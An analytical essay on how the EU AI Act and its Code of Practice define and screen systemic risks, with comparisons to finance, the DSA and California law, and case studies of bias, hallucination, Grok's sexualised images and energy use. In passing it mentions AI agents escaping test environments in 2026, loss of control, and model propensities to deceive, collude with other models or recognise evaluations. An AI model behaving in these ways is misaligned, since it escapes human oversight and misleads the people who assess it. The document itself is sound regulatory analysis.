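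Many more risks can qualify through their negative effects. These need only be reasonably foreseeable, so a provider can't wait for harm to occur. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories commit to the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and are expected to extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Palumbo notes that a provider with only a few customers can still generate systemic risk, because the criteria in the Act include capabilities as well as reach.

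Palumbo thinks the seemingly closed list of five interests is effectively open-ended because it includes "society as a whole". Even unemployment and inequality caused by automation might fit, although either is hard to trace to one model.

### What has to spread

The definition ends with "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", and it is unclear what "that" refers to. Hacker and colleagues quote the definition with an extra "and" before this phrase, which would mean that the risk itself must be able to spread. The official text has no "and", so the phrase could equally describe the negative effects mentioned just before it. On that reading, a risk that qualified through reach would not have to meet this condition.

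Neither version works well for a biological weapon, which ought to be an easy case. If someone uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen and then releases it, the disease spreads from person to person, not from the model's developer to a software firm and on to the firm's customers. The model's ability to help make a pathogen can pass along that chain, though, and every product built on the model may share it.

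Flaws can also spread through the products built on a model. Hacker and colleagues describe a biased model that underlies hundreds of applications and carries the same errors into hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They call this spread into products vertical, and contrast it with the horizontal spread among users that the DSA addresses. The most workable reading is therefore that the source of the harm, whether a capability or a flaw, must be able to spread through products built on the model, while the harm itself can spread in any way.

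Models that do damage before release, as the escaped agents did in 2026, are a harder case. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would be almost pointless if a risk had to have already passed down the value chain. The word "can" in the definition can be read to include risks that haven't spread yet. A model that its developer intends to sell could later end up in thousands of products, so its dangerous capabilities can spread at scale even if the accident happens in the laboratory. This reading doesn't cover a model that a company plans to use only internally.

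### The examples in recital 110

*Recital 110*, published on the European Commission's website, gives examples of systemic risks. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. Other examples are harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists concerns from "international approaches", including chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

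The recital is broader than Article 3(65) on nearly every point. It refers to general-purpose models, not only the most advanced ones. It doesn't require an impact on the Union market or mention the value chain. It includes bias that harms individuals, with no suggestion that the harm must be widespread.

Older models already produce plenty of bias and disinformation, so on the strictest reading of "specific to", neither could ever be a systemic risk. The legislature would then have chosen examples for the recitals that fail its own definition. Courts use recitals to choose between readings of an article, so this is a good reason to reject the strictest reading.

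Comparing levels of risk fits Recital 110 better, because the recital describes systemic risks as increasing with both capability and reach. Its examples are things that models "could" cause, so each may or may not qualify, depending on the evidence. Disinformation would qualify if frontier models made campaigns much more persuasive than older models could, but not if they only produced the same posts in slightly better prose. Whether discrimination and false information qualify depends on how those problems change as models improve.

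The recital also lists conditions that influence systemic risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Two models with identical capabilities can therefore pose different levels of risk. If anyone can download and alter one model, while the other runs only on its developer's computers, their providers may properly reach different conclusions about the same hazard.

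### Systemic risk in finance

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has a clearer meaning. EU law has defined it since 2010 as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. A much-cited academic definition by Kaufman and Scott, which Hacker and colleagues quote, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". For example, when one bank fails, banks that lent to it can become unable to pay their own debts, depositors elsewhere can take fright, and banks that were sound a week earlier can fail too. In a passage that Carey quotes, Kaufman and Scott add that one sign of systemic risk is that most parts of the system begin to move together, which regulators can measure.

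The shock that starts a financial crisis can also come from outside the network of institutions, as Hacker and colleagues note. Carey is therefore not quite right to say that financial systemic risk comes from inside that network, whereas AI risk also comes from the way models interact with society. The more important difference is that people who study financial crises know which system might fail and have a fair idea of how failure spreads through it, while Article 3(65) doesn't specify a system.

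Palumbo offers two ways to identify the system in "systemic risk". It could be the source of the risk, meaning the model and everything connected to it, or the thing at risk, such as public debate or health care. Palumbo thinks the Act covers both, but that the second must be part of the meaning, because an ordinary risk assessment would already consider how a product's dangers spread. However, no general theory explains how social systems of this kind break down. The second meaning is especially hard to apply to fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. If a model helps employers reject 10,000 qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, it isn't clear whether that is damage to a system or 10,000 separate wrongs.

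The Act also departs from finance by looking at one model at a time. Financial crises often start when many institutions do the same thing at once. Hacker and colleagues expect an equivalent in AI, where several institutions might use different models that were trained on similar data and all react to a shock in the same way. Each provider could assess its own model carefully and find nothing wrong. Hacker and colleagues instead propose criteria that don't depend on how advanced a model is: the scale of the damage, harm to groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual losses, difficulty of reversal, and connections that let a failure cascade.

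### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the DSA lists systemic risks but does not define the term. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections, civic discourse and public security, and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and well-being. The list is not exhaustive, but a platform doesn't have to decide whether a listed risk, such as discrimination, is systemic before assessing it.

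Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, mainly because the DSA has no market requirement and is not limited to the most advanced services. They also report critics' argument that the DSA lacks a core definition of systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms.

The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a large platform builds a general-purpose AI model into its service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages the risks as the DSA requires is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues' main example of a risk from such a combination is xAI's model Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale on X. They also argue that the AI Act is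 wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models, citing image models well behind the frontier that produce such images too.

The EU dealt with this harm separately, in a July 2026 law that bans putting an AI system on the market for the purpose of generating such images, or if it foreseeably generates them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies whether or not the underlying model is advanced. The law can therefore prohibit creating a risk even if that risk fails the test in Article 3(65). But the legislature has to notice each such harm and pass a rule against it, and in this case it did so after the images had spread.

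### California's numerical thresholds

Unlike the EU, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets numerical thresholds for harm. As enacted in September 2025, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

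A company can apply this test without asking what a system is or whether rights are part of a market, but some of the results are rather arbitrary. A thousand separate thefts of $10 million each add up to $10 billion, but none of them comes near the threshold. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that costs $2 billion, the clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply, because people were supervising the model. The test doesn't cover discrimination at all, however many people suffer from it. Article 3(65) could in principle cover all three cases.

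The numbers also leave room for judgment, because they specify how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A developer still has to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of 60 deaths is a "material" risk, which is as subjective as deciding what counts as a "significant impact" under the EU's definition.

### Uncertainty and flexibility

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis. Karathanasis finds Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk ambiguous and some of its terms redundant, especially "high-impact" and "significant impact". Karathanasis says the definition can be read in two ways, which raise different problems about where the risk comes from and how far its effect on the market extends.

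"High-impact capabilities" and "significant impact" mean different things, so calling them redundant is a little unfair. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the best models, even if nobody uses it. "Significant impact" refers to effects in the world. The drafters' real mistake was using "impact" in both terms, which can lead readers to assume that a model with high-impact capabilities has already had a high impact.

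Karathanasis worries more about how providers will use the ambiguity. A provider could admit that a risk is significant and still argue that it isn't systemic, or that it doesn't fit the Code's categories. This worry is justified for risks that each provider screens for itself. A provider that wants to avoid assessing a risk can read "specific to" and "Union market" as narrowly as possible, and the Commission would find it hard to fine a company for a reading that a competent lawyer could defend. The worry is weaker for the Code's four mandatory risks, because signatories must assess them in any case.

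Carey argues more broadly that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. Part of the argument is that the definition is circular. Systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which depend on whatever the best models can do at the time, so neither term identifies a harm that the law is meant to prevent. The thresholds are based on past models, and any revision will be based on only slightly more recent ones. Carey argues that each time, the legislature appears to have made a decision but has only postponed it. The decision then falls partly to the companies whose models create the risk, since they took part in drafting the Code and carry out the assessments.

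Carey's description is partly out of date. Carey wrote it before the Code was final, and the Code's four mandatory risks name harms to prevent. The description is still accurate for the other risks, two years after the Act entered into force.

One reply is that the legislature had to leave the definition open because nobody in 2024 could list what models would be able to do in 2026. Carey accepts that very detailed rules can stop a regulator from adapting, and one of Carey's examples supports the reply. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later questioned whether it was wise to keep taking the large ones. Once the science had changed, a vaguer duty to fish sustainably would have been easier to adjust than the precise rule on nets.

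The reply works for some parts of Article 3(65) but not for others. "Significant", "reasonably foreseeable" and "society as a whole" are usefully vague. Regulators can give these terms more content as they learn more, and the terms can cover dangers the definition doesn't mention, such as agents breaking out of their test environments. But "specific to" has three incompatible meanings, and no discovery about AI will reveal which one the legislature intended. Such discoveries also won't settle whether rights are part of the Union market or what has to spread along the value chain. Leaving these questions open lets two providers with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions about the same risk, without helping the law keep up with technology.

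The Commission could answer most of these questions without new legislation. It has said it will review its guidelines as the technology and the market develop, and a revision could state which older models to use for the comparison and roughly how much worse a risk has to be. A wrong answer would be fairly easy to correct, since the guidelines don't bind providers and the Commission can rewrite them.

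## Screening risks outside the mandatory list

Signatories to the Code have to resolve the ambiguities in Article 3(65), because they must decide which of each model's risks are systemic. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) sets out the procedure for this in Measure 2.1 and the criteria in Appendix 1.

### Two routes onto the list

The four specified systemic risks go onto every signatory's list automatically, so even a company that is sure its model can't help anyone build a weapon must analyse that risk.

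Every other risk has to pass a screening in three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, based on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1.
2. It analyses the nature of each candidate (using Appendix 1.2) and its sources (using Appendix 1.3).
3. It decides, on the basis of that analysis, which candidates are systemic.

When compiling the list, the signatory must consider three kinds of information. The first is general research, such as literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with people affected by models. The second is what the signatory knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and any other initiative the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

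A risk that passes screening gets the same basic treatment as the four mandatory risks. The signatory writes scenarios for how the harm might occur, evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A risk that fails screening gets none of this, so keeping a borderline risk can add weeks of work and perhaps delay a release, while dropping it requires a few paragraphs of explanation.

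Dropping a risk is easier still because the Code requires model evaluations only for risks that the signatory has already identified as systemic. The signatory may run them earlier, but nothing in Measure 2.1 expressly stops it from ruling out discrimination without testing its own model for bias.

### The example risks

Appendix 1.1 gives examples of the five types of risk. They include major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security and democratic processes. Other examples are concentration of power and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

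Signatories commit to drawing on these examples when they compile their list. They can still leave one out for a factual reason, for example that a text-only model can't generate photographs. But a signatory whose list didn't mention discrimination would have trouble showing that it had followed the measure. Signatories have more freedom to exclude a risk later, when they decide whether it is systemic.

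### The nature of a systemic risk

Appendix 1.2 separates "essential" from "contributing" characteristics. The three essential ones come from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The Code's essential characteristics are close to the Act's definition but not identical. The Act leaves unclear what has to spread, whereas the Code specifies that it is the impact. This wording is awkward for a flaw that passes into hundreds of products and does a different kind of damage in each, because no single impact spreads with the flaw. The Code also treats reach as a contributing characteristic rather than an essential one. Neither change can alter the law, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence.

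The six contributing characteristics are easier to apply:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows as models improve, or first appears at the frontier.
- **Reach-dependent:** the risk grows with the number of people and firms using the model.
- **High velocity:** the harm can arrive before anyone can respond, as when a faked announcement sets off a bank run.
- **Compounding or cascading:** one harm triggers others, as when a power cut stops the water pumps.
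- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** an intimate picture, once thousands of people have copied it, is an obvious case.
- **Asymmetric:** a few people can do disproportionate damage, for example by releasing a pathogen.

The Code doesn't say how many contributing characteristics a risk should have or how much each one counts, and they can't make up for a missing essential characteristic. For example, sexual images of children can spread within hours, are nearly impossible to withdraw and may come from a handful of users. But if weaker models pose the same risk, a signatory can conclude that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it.

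### The sources of a risk

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. All three lists are open-ended.

Fraud shows how the three groups differ. A model's ability to write a convincing fake message from someone's bank is a capability. A tendency to deceive people without being told to is a propensity. Access to a system that sends a million emails a day is an affordance.

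The capabilities range from finding ways to attack computer systems to recognising when an evaluation is under way. The propensities include discriminatory bias, unreliability, collusion with other models and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's protected interests. The remaining sources of risk include the number of users, how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails, and the balance between attackers and defenders. This balance can change even if the model doesn't, for example when hospitals improve their security.

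For AI agents, the AI Act Service Desk highlights autonomous operation, long-term planning, access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

Unlike the other entries in the list of capabilities, "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" is defined by harm. A tester can check whether a model processes images or operates a web browser without deciding whether that is harmful. For this entry, the tester has to start from a violated right and work out which capabilities could lead to the violation. Ranking job applications, recognising faces and summarising police files could all qualify, but whether any of them infringes a right depends largely on what an employer or a police force does with the result.

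Systemic risks must be specific to capabilities, so a signatory that wants to assess a risk to fundamental rights can cite the entry to link that risk to a capability. But the entry doesn't identify anything that frontier models do and older ones don't, and a signatory that would rather not assess the risk can point that out.

### Four candidates

Hacker and colleagues apply the Act's definition to discrimination, false statements and environmental damage. The table also includes non-consensual sexual images. In the table, "specific to" again means that the risk is significantly higher with a frontier model than with a less advanced one.

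| Candidate | Grows with capability? | Grows with reach? | Grows with size alone? | Easiest reason to screen it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Unclear; open bias can fall while hidden bias persists | Yes | No consistent pattern | Better models are not reliably more biased |
| Confident false statements | Errors usually become rarer but harder to notice | Yes | Usually not; larger models tend to make fewer errors | Weaker models get more wrong |
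| Non-consensual sexual images | Somewhat; editing becomes easier and more realistic | Strongly | No evidence that it does | Much weaker image models can make them |
| Environmental damage | Not directly | Yes, through the volume of use | Yes, through computation | Energy use is not a capability |

### Discrimination at scale

Developers have become better at training models not to express prejudice openly. Hidden bias, which shows in a model's associations and choices, is harder to remove. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which hidden bias seemed to increase with model size in the Llama and GPT families, but they call the overall evidence mixed.

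Results from 2025 confirm that capable models still have this problem. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* tested eight models trained to avoid prejudice and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* gave models a hiring task. Once the task included realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models discriminated in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

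Neither result settles whether the risk is *specific to* high-impact capabilities. To establish that it is, someone would have to run the same realistic tasks on frontier and older models and find that the frontier models do significantly worse.

The other essential characteristics are easier to establish. Hacker and colleagues point out that bias harms the market as well as the applicants, because biased hiring keeps people out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. The same bias can enter every product built on the model. If recruiters used those products to sort 500,000 applicants from one group, a gap of ten percentage points in interview rates would mean 50,000 fewer interviews.

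Hacker and colleagues treat discrimination as a systemic risk mainly because advanced models are used more widely. A provider could reasonably dismiss wider use as an effect of popularity. It could add that its new model scores better than the last one on standard bias tests, and that the Act's high-risk rules already cover hiring and credit. The point about standard tests is the weakest of these, since Karvonen and Marks found that bias can stay hidden until the task looks realistic.

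### Confident false statements

Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods fluently and with invented sources. The Code lists the tendency to hallucinate as a source of risk and false content as an example of a risk. Hacker and colleagues read the Code as recognising hallucination as a potential systemic risk, but a signatory still has to decide whether the risk is systemic.

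Hallucination rates have mostly fallen over time, with exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in o3's system card that the model hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. Four months later, the company reported that GPT-5's answers, when it reasoned before replying, were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The two results come from different tests and can't be combined, but they show how a provider's conclusion about the trend could depend on which models it compared.

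A falling error rate doesn't have to mean less harm. The number of people a model misleads depends on how many answers it gives, how often they are wrong and how often someone acts on the mistake. Take an older model that gives 10 million answers a day, gets 10% wrong and has users who act on 5% of the errors:

10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50,000 harmful errors a day

A better model might get only 4% wrong, but write so convincingly that users act on 10% of its errors. If it gives 100 million answers a day, the result is:

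100,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 400,000 harmful errors a day

That is eight times as many. If the better model gave only 10 million answers, as the older one did, it would cause 40,000, fewer than the older model, so the whole increase in this example comes from reach. Capability would make things worse only if users' trust rose faster than the error rate fell, and someone would have to measure whether it did.

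Hacker and colleagues similarly see, at best, "a narrow road" to treating hallucination as systemic. Hallucination is probably the easiest of the four risks for a provider to screen out on the evidence. The exception would be a specific danger that grows with capability, such as false medical advice so well argued that doctors stop checking it.

### Non-consensual sexual images: the Grok case

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures by asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to undress the women, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly.

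The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced in 11 days, The Independent reported. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up, that is about 3 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and made a more conservative estimate that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained them.

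These are counts of sexualised images. CCDH did not check for consent (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so some of the people shown may have agreed to the edits. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats that figure as a minimum, but it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

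*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, provides the best evidence on what drove the harm. The nonprofit collected 20,000 of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women. Users could get these images with plain requests, without any trick to get past safeguards. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%. X had restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January, and AI Forensics infers that the company had also added some safeguards. The smaller pool of users may explain part of the fall. X had changed who could use the model and what the software around it allowed, but nothing suggests that the model itself had become less capable in those two weeks.

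The comparison with older tools also suggests that reach mattered more than capability. According to The New York Times, Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. But Hacker and colleagues point out that people had been making such pictures for years with models far behind the frontier. The main differences with Grok were that users could request edits to millions of photographs by replying to them, and that it published the results automatically. Better image editing surely helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

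A provider in xAI's position could therefore write a legally plausible case for screening the risk out, though it would be uncomfortable to read after what happened in January. It could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models can also undress people in photographs. It could also argue that the images spread between users of one social network, whereas the definition requires spread across a value chain.

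AI Forensics asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI, which signed the safety chapter, had kept its commitment to identify risks from such images. AI Forensics' brief wrongly places these risks in Appendix 1.4, the mandatory list. They are in Appendix 1.1, so xAI had committed to considering them but not necessarily to assessing them as a systemic risk. Seck and Maier (2026) correctly say in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the provider decides whether to include them.

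It is also possible that Measure 2.1 did not apply to the model that drew the pictures. A chatbot can pass a request to a separate image model, and if that model falls outside the systemic-risk category, the measure doesn't require its provider to screen for risks. The language model's provider should still consider the connection to the image model, because Appendix 1.3 lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk.

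The Commission instead acted under the DSA, announcing on 26 January 2026 that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open at the start of December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to AI Forensics, the DSA doesn't currently cover Grok's separate website and app. So a platform could omit the chatbot from its DSA assessment while the developer screened out the same risk under the AI Act.

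The ban in the July 2026 amending law now fills part of this gap. It has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It also binds deployers who use a system to make such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*. The ban requires a company to have reasonable safeguards in its product even if it screens the risk out under the Code. In March, Seck and Maier warned that the drafts then under negotiation might not cover pictures of women in bikinis, which made up many of Grok's images.

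### Environmental damage

Training and running large models take a lot of electricity, and cooling the computers often takes water. Hacker and colleagues think the resulting environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk because the most advanced models use disproportionately more of both, particularly "reasoning" models that do a lot of computation before they answer. They rely on work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on the economic costs of climate change to establish the effect on the Union market.

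Training emissions rise with model size. Meta estimated that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model emitted 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 2,040 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model took about six times the computation and caused a little over four times the emissions.

But a larger model is not necessarily more capable, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation. In August 2025 Google estimated that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps had fallen 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours, while the models improved. If the risk came from capability, it should have risen over that year. A provider that halved its electricity use without changing what its model could do would halve the damage. This is the weakest part of Hacker and colleagues' argument, because Article 3(65)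 requires the risk to be specific to a model's capabilities, and this damage depends on how much computation the model uses.

A provider could also argue that its own model's impact isn't significant. At Google's median electricity use per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.003% of the electricity the EU generates. This is an underestimate, because it excludes training and because long tasks by AI agents use far more electricity than a median prompt. The industry total is much larger. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected this to reach about 945 by 2030. The Act's focus on individual models matters a great deal here, because every provider can truthfully report that its model contributes only a small share of a large problem.

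Environmental damage is the best measured of the four candidate risks, but the case for treating it as systemic under the Act is the weakest. Rules on data centres and energy would address it more directly.

### What the Model Report must disclose

A signatory that screens out a risk must leave some record of doing so. Measure 7.3 requires it to describe in its Model Report how it identified systemic risks among the five types. It must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, and what remains uncertain about those assumptions. For the risks it found systemic, it must describe and justify its findings, including its estimates of probability and severity.

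Measure 7.3 does not expressly require signatories to list the candidate risks they rejected and give a reason for each. A conscientious signatory would include such a list, since it is hard to describe a screening process without saying what it screened out. A less conscientious one might write that it had considered the examples in Appendix 1.1 and found that only the four specified risks were systemic. The AI Office could object that this doesn't describe a process, but only if it noticed the omission.

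Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office on request how they followed the chapter. They don't have to keep this information in one place and can wait to compile it until the AI Office asks.

The public may learn much less, because Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level. If a company dismisses discrimination as a systemic risk, outside researchers who would disagree may never find out.

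Screening a risk out also doesn't exempt a provider from reporting incidents. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory whose model leads to a serious incident that breaches EU obligations protecting fundamental rights must submit a first report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, whether or not the risk was on its list. The incident then informs its next screening. Signatories must also consider incidents involving similar models, so other companies with image generators can't reasonably ignore the Grok case or treat the risk as hypothetical when they compile their lists, though they can still decide that the risk isn't systemic.

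### How far the recitals limit discretion

Once a signatory has identified a risk as systemic and found it unacceptable, it must mitigate the risk before going ahead. Seck and Maier therefore overstate the provider's freedom a little when they call it far from desirable that a provider alone should judge whether a risk is acceptable and be free not to mitigate it. Signatories have the most discretion at the screening stage, and three of the chapter's recitals restrict it.

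Recital (g), which invokes the precautionary principle and calls for extrapolating current trends, matters most for discrimination. A provider can't treat mixed evidence as proof that bias doesn't grow with capability, and if use of its model is doubling every year, it should assess the harm the model could do to a larger number of users. Precaution doesn't strengthen the case for treating environmental damage as a systemic risk, because the main objection is the legal point that energy use isn't a capability, which more data wouldn't change.

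Under recital (i), signatories interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and they must read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, which supports including non-consensual sexual images, since the harm is severe and has already happened on a huge scale. But by definition, a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a good-faith reading can't make a risk systemic if it clearly fails that requirement.

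Good faith rules out picking a reading of "systemic risk" to suit each result. A company might exclude discrimination as a systemic risk because older models are biased too, false statements because its new model makes fewer than the old one, and sexual images because they spread through a social network and not a value chain. Each reason is defensible alone, but if the company applied none of these tests to the risks it kept, the AI Office could fairly conclude that it had done this.

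Recital (a) is less well known but may be more useful in practice. Under it, signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A quick check might conclusively show that a text-only model can't produce photographs, but it could hardly rule out hiring bias, where research findings conflict and the result depends on how realistic the test is. On this reading, the recital partly closes the gap in Measure 2.1, because a provider would have to test for a disputed risk before dismissing it.

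However, recitals guide interpretation, and a company could dispute how much they add to the measures. The AI Office can act more directly by sending signatories information about a particular risk, which Measure 2.1 obliges them to take into account when they compile their lists. It can also issue guidance on the Act, for example on which older model to use for comparison, and recital (i) requires signatories to read the chapter in line with that guidance.

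## How the four mandatory risks were chosen

The Code's drafters decided that four specified risks are systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore don't screen these risks. The first draft had six mandatory risks, including large-scale discrimination. When the drafters removed discrimination from the list in March 2025, several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act accused them of reinterpreting the Act.

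The Act calls for a list of this kind but does not specify what should be on it. Under Article 56, codes of practice should identify the type and nature of systemic risks at EU level, and according to recital 116, the Code should help establish a taxonomy of them.

### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) followed in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) in March.

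| Version | Mandatory | Left to signatories | Dropped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | They *may* add others, such as major accidents, privacy and surveillance, critical infrastructure, the environment and human agency | Starting point |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | They *commit to considering* infrastructure failures, privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other large-scale harms | Automated AI research loses its own entry; the entry on manipulation no longer mentions disinformation |
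| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | They *may choose* to assess discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, sexual abuse images, major accidents, democratic processes, the environment and others | Discrimination becomes optional; surveillance, human agency and reliance on a few models disappear from the lists |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | They *must draw on* a set of examples, including discrimination, when they compile risks to screen | Economic security replaces financial stability; public mental health and concentration of power are new |

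The list shrank twice after November, although the drafters had expected it to grow. They had asked that month which risks to add and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, neither of which became a mandatory risk.

Automated AI research had its own entry in the November draft because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The second draft made it an example under loss of human oversight. The final Code lists it as a possible cause of loss of control and as a capability that can be a source of risk.

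The merger narrowed the concern. Suppose a model lets a company do five years of AI research in one year, while its staff can still correct the model or shut it down at any time. This case fits the November entry, which was about the pace of development, but it fits the final entry only if the research could lead to people losing control of a model. A signatory worried about speed for other reasons has to add that risk through its own screening.

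Discrimination stayed on the list in December, but the drafters narrowed it to the risk that a model's propensities cause illegal discrimination on a large scale. The entry left out intentional misuse, so it didn't cover an employer who deliberately used a model to reject applicants from an ethnic group. The word "propensities" caused a bigger problem because it provided an argument for removing the entry. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to capabilities, but the drafters defined propensities as characteristics *beyond* capabilities.

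The second draft is also the only one that explains in any detail how the drafters chose the risks. They considered whether a risk fitted Article 3(65), including whether it was specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered speed, irreversibility, cascading effects and asymmetric impact, four features that later became contributing characteristics. Their practical criteria were that major international frameworks should recognise the risk, that a model's provider should be able to assess it, and that someone should already have shown that aspects of it can be assessed. The frameworks they named were the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

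The list that the drafters drew up with these criteria included discrimination. Three months later they had removed it, and they cited no new evidence about bias in their summary of changes. They had also deleted the practical criteria, explaining that these might change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances.

### What the research could tell the drafters

Eight days after the first draft came out, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) offered a much longer list based on the academic literature. The team tested two sets of search terms on three databases and kept the one with the higher share of relevant results, about 25% compared with 13%. The full search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced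 these to 86. From a quick first reading of those 86, the team identified 13 categories and 50 sources of systemic risk.

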